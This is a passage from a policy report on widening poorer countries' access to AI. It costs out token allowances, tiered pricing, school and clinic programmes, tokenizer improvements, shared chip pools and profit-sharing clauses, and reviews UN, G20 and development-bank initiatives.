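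Altman replies that OpenAI is buying enormous amounts of computing power partly to bring its cost down. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast, but prices for the newest flagship models have fallen much more slowly. His argument therefore supports the promise of useful AI for everyone better than the promise of "a lot of compute power".

New medicines discovered with AI could help people who never use a chatbot. This is the best reason to think that a company could benefit humanity without equal access to its AI, but it is still a forecast.

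Developers can also say that safety sometimes requires limits, as OpenAI did in its original announcement. In the April principles, Altman expects periods when the company may have to give users less freedom to make society more resilient. Safety concerns can justify holding back a model that is good at hacking, but they don't explain why a developer keeps an ordinary chatbot out of a particular poor country or serves some languages badly.

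Much of the work that poorer countries need could continue even if frontier development stopped. Mark Suzman, chief executive of the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that he would want to build language data for existing tools "even if AI was frozen right now". ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026) reports that the foundation has pledged $1 billion for AI work. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least as much in a year, across a wider range of causes that includes medical research and protection against AI's dangers.

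### What could companies publish?

Developers already hold data that could settle some of these arguments. In a post for the Center for Global Development, the economist Daniel Björkegren lists figures that developers could calculate from their records. The table shows which promises each figure would test.

| Data | Promise it would test |
|---|---|
| Share of users with cheap and with expensive phones, and how much each group uses AI | Everyone can afford it |
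| Share of use through phone apps, voice calls and text messages | Everyone can afford it, including people without a smartphone |
| Languages of requests in each country, compared with people's first languages | People everywhere do use it, and the goal of reaching 3.4 billion people |
| Share of requests that fail or that users abandon, by language | Everyone ends up better off, since a useless answer helps nobody |
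| Rural and urban use in each country | People everywhere do use it |
| What people with cheap phones, in remote areas or using local languages ask about | Everyone ends up better off |

National averages don't show whether AI reaches the poor. Suppose 10% of people use AI in each of two countries. In one, all the users belong to the richest tenth of the population, while in the other they come equally from every income group. Both countries have the same diffusion rate, but AI reaches the poor only in the second.

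Björkegren suspects that many poorer countries are closer to the first case. Their early users often write software and probably speak English or another international language. If 95% of requests to Claude in India were in English, for example, that would suggest a very different group of users than if 40% were in Indian languages.

Some poorer people use AI. Björkegren's team found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a chatbot more often than web search, mostly to look up facts, but also to ask how to deal with insurance claims and awkward situations with supervisors. Standard categories of use, which researchers designed around office work, can miss needs like these. Björkegren therefore suggests new categories for farming, health, business advice and dealing with government offices.

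The figures would have weaknesses. A cheap phone is only a rough sign of a low income, and a request for homework help does not show that the student learned anything. Developers also know little about the people who reach their models through another company's app, such as a farming service, so they would need those companies' help. In countries with few users, developers would have to combine small groups to protect privacy.

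The list also has no figure for model quality. A student on a free plan and an engineer with a $200 subscription both count as ChatGPT users. Developers could add each model's share of use in every country and the computing power behind that use. These figures would be the most direct test of Altman's promise to give everyone "a lot of compute power".

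## What would widen access, and what would it cost?

Giving a billion people daily use of a small AI model would cost about 1% of what rich countries spend on aid, while a flagship model would cost roughly the whole aid budget. But small models are already free to people who are online, so many of those who still lack AI are held back by something other than the price of tokens. Proposals to widen access therefore differ in which barrier they remove as well as in who pays.

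### A token allowance for a billion people

Suppose one billion people each use 20,000 tokens a day. That is enough for 20 exchanges, each with a 500-token question and a 500-token answer. In a year they would use:

1 billion × 20,000 × 365 = 7.3 quadrillion tokens

At $1 per million tokens, this costs $7.3 billion a year, or $7.30 per person. At $50 per million, it costs $365 billion.

A useful comparison is official development assistance, the grants and cheap loans that governments give to help poorer countries develop. It totalled $174.3 billion from 34 donor governments in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The table also includes two current prices, assuming half the tokens are input and half are output.

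| Average price per million tokens | Example | Cost per year | Share of 2025 aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | GPT-6 Luna | $2.2 billion | 1.3% |
| $1 | Round figure | $7.3 billion | 4.2% |
| $24 | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $175 billion | about 100% |
| $50 | Round figure, above current flagship prices | $365 billion | 209% |

Aid is also shrinking. It fell by 23.1% in real terms from its 2024 level of $215.1 billion, the largest drop on record (OECD, 2026). The OECD projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. Even $7.3 billion would probably have to come from other programmes, and it equals 31% of what these governments gave directly to the least developed countries in 2025.

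The example overstates the cost in some ways. Many of the billion people may already have a free chatbot, so donors would pay for something that companies now give away. Few people would use the full allowance every day, and a buyer this large could negotiate a discount.

It also leaves out most of what people need to use the tokens: a phone, electricity, an internet connection and enough schooling to judge the answers. With GPT-5's tokenizer, 20,000 tokens cover about a seventh as many words in Amharic as in English. The allowance is too small for serious work with agents, since a single 10-million-token job would use 500 days' worth.

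The supply of chips could also be a problem. The allowance averages about 230 million tokens a second, half of them output. If a chip running a medium-sized open model generates 1,000 tokens a second, producing the output would take about 116,000 chips, three times as many as in India's public pool. Meeting demand at busy hours would take more chips, and running a flagship model would take far more.

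### Charging by income, as with medicines

Drug companies sell some vaccines and HIV medicines for much less in poor countries than in rich ones. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, pools the orders of poorer countries to get low prices. Donors pay much of the cost, and each country pays a larger share as its income rises. Digital Watch's *Bridging the Compute Divide* summarises a panel discussion in which speakers looked to Gavi for lessons on sharing computing power.

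A $20-a-month AI plan costs 0.3% of average income in the United States. To take the same share of income in Uganda, it would have to cost 25 cents a month. At API prices, 25 cents would pay for 20 exchanges a day with Luna, a cheaper model, for a month. The same use of a flagship model would need a subsidy of about $14 per user each month.

When chips are scarce, AI is harder to discount than medicine. Another dose of a medicine often costs little to make, so its maker can sell it cheaply without losing money, but every AI answer sold at a discount uses computing power that the company could have sold for more.

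Discounts on API access would be easier to defend if only public institutions could get them. A developer can check that a customer is, for example, a teaching hospital in Kampala, and can notice if the hospital's requests suddenly rise to the volume of a call centre in California. The hospital would get the flagship model at a price it can afford, and the developer would risk little of its ordinary business.

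Generic copies did much to make HIV drugs affordable. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model that competing hosts sell access to, but nobody can sell a generic copy of Fable 5.2.

### Buying tokens for schools and clinics

Governments could also buy AI for people who cannot afford it. The Tech Policy Press essay about the Texas taqueria owner proposes a "Token Floor" for Americans. Congress would create a fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with approved AI companies. Each person would get a monthly allowance to spend with any of these companies. A levy on the largest developers or an existing fund that supports broadband would pay for it.

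Letting people choose their provider keeps one company from capturing the whole programme. It would not solve that problem for every poorer country, because all the American providers are subject to the same government and Anthropic does not serve some of these countries. Few poorer governments could collect a levy from foreign developers as easily as Congress could from American companies.

A programme for clinics would cost far less than one for everybody. A clinic that asks 50 questions a day would spend about $440 a year on Fable, or $5.50 on Luna. Providing Fable to 100,000 clinics would cost about $44 million a year.

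Schools have many more users. If 100 million students each had 40 exchanges a week for 36 weeks, the cost would be about $3.5 billion a year with Fable and $43 million with Luna, the small model. Luna would cost 43 cents per student, compared with $48 per student for the Nigerian tutoring programme.

Some governments have started to buy AI for schools. Estonia agreed in 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT to its secondary schools, but it is a rich country with good internet access. A poorer government could easily pay for accounts that nobody uses. It could reduce that risk by paying for actual use, keeping contracts short and asking for evidence that students learn more.

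### Cheaper text messages

Some barriers would cost little public money to lower. If a billion people each received one AI answer a day as a single text message, delivery would cost $19.5 billion a year at the median price the Center for Global Development found. At the average fee that regulators set for messages between networks, it would cost about $220 million. The extra traffic would be modest, since people and companies already send more than 6 trillion text messages a year.

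Lower prices would cost mobile operators money, so they would probably resist. They might also raise other charges or invest less in rural networks. A regulator could start with a smaller reform, requiring operators to publish their prices and offer start-ups the bulk rate. This would help because small organisations sometimes pay up to ten times as much per message as large ones, and the regulator would not have to set a price for everyone.

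In many countries, providers of other basic services such as electricity and water often charge less for the first units a household uses. Mobile operators, however, commonly charge occasional users more per message.

### Better tokenizers and language data

A more efficient tokenizer lowers the cost of using a model in a given language by splitting the same text into fewer tokens. Llama 4's tokenizer needs 59% fewer tokens for Amharic text than GPT-5's does. The developer pays for the improvement once, when it trains a new model, and the savings apply to every later request.

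Developers have little commercial reason to add entries for small languages to a model's token vocabulary. Each new entry makes the vocabulary larger or displaces a piece of another language. A large buyer could help by asking for token counts in local languages before it signs a contract, because two models with the same price per token can have very different prices per answer.

Donors or governments would need to pay for language data, because few companies would earn back the cost of recording thousands of hours of speech in a language with few speakers. The speakers also need to agree. Brookings reports that Māori communities in New Zealand have refused to join projects to include underrepresented languages in AI, because they do not trust technology companies with the commercial use of their knowledge. They are developing their own rules for controlling the data. Paying for more recordings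 will not overcome that objection unless the contracts give communities real control.

### Sharing chips between countries

UNDP wants neighbouring countries to pool computing power, data and basic models. It suggests a cloud service for AI research across Southeast Asia and a South Asian project to build models for local languages. Countries that buy together could also bargain harder with suppliers.

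At $3 an hour each, 1,000 chips cost about $26 million a year if they run around the clock. Ten countries could share the bill for about $2.6 million each. If the chips often sat idle, the countries would do better to rent chips only when they need them.

Sharing a computing centre makes it easier to keep the chips busy, but the member countries have to agree on whose work runs first and whose laws protect the data. The host country could also cut the others off in a dispute. Hospitals would need firmer guarantees of access than the scientists who share South Africa's centre, because patient care can't wait for research jobs to finish.

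Companies might donate chip time or expert help instead of cash. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025) proposes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agree on how to value such gifts. The method matters because companies can use list prices rather than their own costs. If tokens cost a developer a quarter of what it charges, a gift of tokens valued at $50 million at list prices costs it $12.5 million.

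### Sharing AI profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives this as an example of sharing benefits deliberately instead of leaving their distribution to the market.

Suppose a company promises to give away 10% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is about $1.2 trillion. The company would give away nothing if it earned $1 trillion in a year, and $30 billion, about 17% of current aid, if it earned $1.5 trillion.

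No company has ever made a profit that large, so the promise is easy to make and would provide no money in 2027. It could matter a great deal if AI ever concentrates wealth on that scale.

The company would also have to keep the promise until the profits arrive. By then, its investors and directors may have changed, and they would have hundreds of billions of dollars to gain by reinterpreting it. The closest thing to a test of such a promise was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which the company removed long before the cap could have produced a windfall.

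*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, describes arrangements that could begin sooner. Governments could spend more on aid as AI raises their tax revenue, or an "AI Growth Bond" could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The bond would need a lot of capital, because $3 billion of shares paying a 1% dividend would yield $30 million a year. Young companies that reinvest their profits may pay no dividend.

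Donors' motives affect what they are willing to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* describes three: speeding up growth in poorer countries, helping those countries control their own technology, and geopolitical aims such as winning cooperation on AI rules. Money for health workers serves the first. Chips and model parameters serve the second better, but may also spread dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, therefore combines sharing money and technology with limits on the spread of such capabilities.

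### What governments and development banks have promised

The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Contributions would be voluntary. The UN report ranks countries in five tiers, and the first $1–3 billion would lift some from the lowest tier to the next in two to four years.

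António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for a $3 billion fund at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. UN News (2026) quotes him as saying this is less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. The sum would pay for about five months of the billion-person allowance at $1 per million tokens, though the fund is meant for skills and infrastructure as well as computing.

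The summit was the first in its series held in the Global South. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) had urged India to use it to agree on practical ways to share AI's benefits. Eighty-six countries endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026). Endorsing it does not commit a country to pay anything. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from South Centre, a research body run jointly by developing countries, calls for the UN to carry the summit's results forward.

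The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi the same month. They hope to raise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (eTrade for all, 2026). That is $250 per job, which is very little unless the partners expect most of the investment to come from elsewhere. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the initiative began moving from planning to work in five countries in October.

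| Initiative | Amount announced | Money delivered |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion at first (target) | No public total |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 (target) | No public total |
| Manchester Compact | None | None; planned for 2027 |

The first two amounts are fundraising targets, so adding them to other AI aid would exaggerate what poorer countries have received. The initiatives could avoid the confusion by reporting separately what donors have promised, what they have paid and what has reached projects.

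Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva in July 2026 for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Co-Chairs' summary calls for poorer countries to gain the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as use it, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). ITU (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building capacity first in the written consultations before the meeting. At the meeting, South Centre (2026) asked for financing and measurable progress.

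The UN is poorly placed to supply that financing. Donors' core contributions to the UN system fell by 27% in 2025, mainly because the United States cut its own by 87%. Their core support rose by 6.4% for the World Bank and by 11.9% for regional development banks. New money for AI may therefore be easier to channel through the banks, but much of what they provide is loans, which borrowers must repay even if an AI project fails.

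Politics is another obstacle. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But at the Security Council that month, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries. Poorer countries may find it easier to get help from either the United States or China than from a fund that needs the support of both.

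Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors. None concerns prices, languages or aid. Britain also offers other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which could help them test models but not pay for them.

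Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Adding a large fund for poorer countries might make it harder to get them to agree. Smaller additions could fit the plan better, such as a minimum notice period before a developer or government cuts off a hospital abroad. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, asks the G7 group of rich democracies to treat countries in the Global South as active partners and share opportunities to develop AI.

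### Which should come first?

One view is that poorer countries should get the best models as soon as possible, because every month of delay leaves their workers and firms further behind. For a clinic with 50 questions a day, a flagship model costs about $430 a year more than a free one, so even a small improvement in patients' health could justify it. The trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone mostly compared AI with no AI, which cannot show whether the flagship is worth the extra money. That would require a trial comparing a flagship with a free model in the same schools or clinics.

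People who put local capacity first think access to foreign products is not enough. Klinova, in *The case for a global push on pro-development AI*, calls for tools that meet the needs of poorer countries and are built with the people who will use them. She sees this as a complement to broad access and shared profits. Her case would be stronger if local tools beat cheap general models on local tasks, and if clinics and governments kept paying for them after the grants ended. Another sudden cutoff like the one in June 2026 would also make local capacity more valuable.

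A third group would spend first on electricity, schooling and health. UNDP points to One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave cheap computers to schoolchildren. Without trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections, many of the laptops went unused or were misused. Students who were already ahead have also gained most from AI tutoring, which suggests better basic schooling would make later spending on AI more useful.

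Basic services also last longer than tokens. If it costs $1,000 to connect a household of five to electricity, $7.3 billion would connect about 36 million people. Donors would have to spend that much every year to fund the token allowance. But roughly two-thirds of people in the Global South are already online, and new power lines wouldn't help those who already have electricity. UNDP therefore recommends different plans for different countries, starting with basic connections and tools that work offline where capacity is lowest.

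Donors could test the three priorities against each other. They could divide 400 clinics at random into four groups and give three groups an extra $1,000 per clinic each year. The first would spend it on a flagship model, the second on a locally adapted tool and training, and the third on solar panels and medicine. The fourth would carry on as before. If each clinic saw 1,000 patients, the trial would cover 400,000 people, enough to have some chance of detecting a modest effect on their health. The extra budgets would total $300,000 a year, though following so many patients would cost much more.
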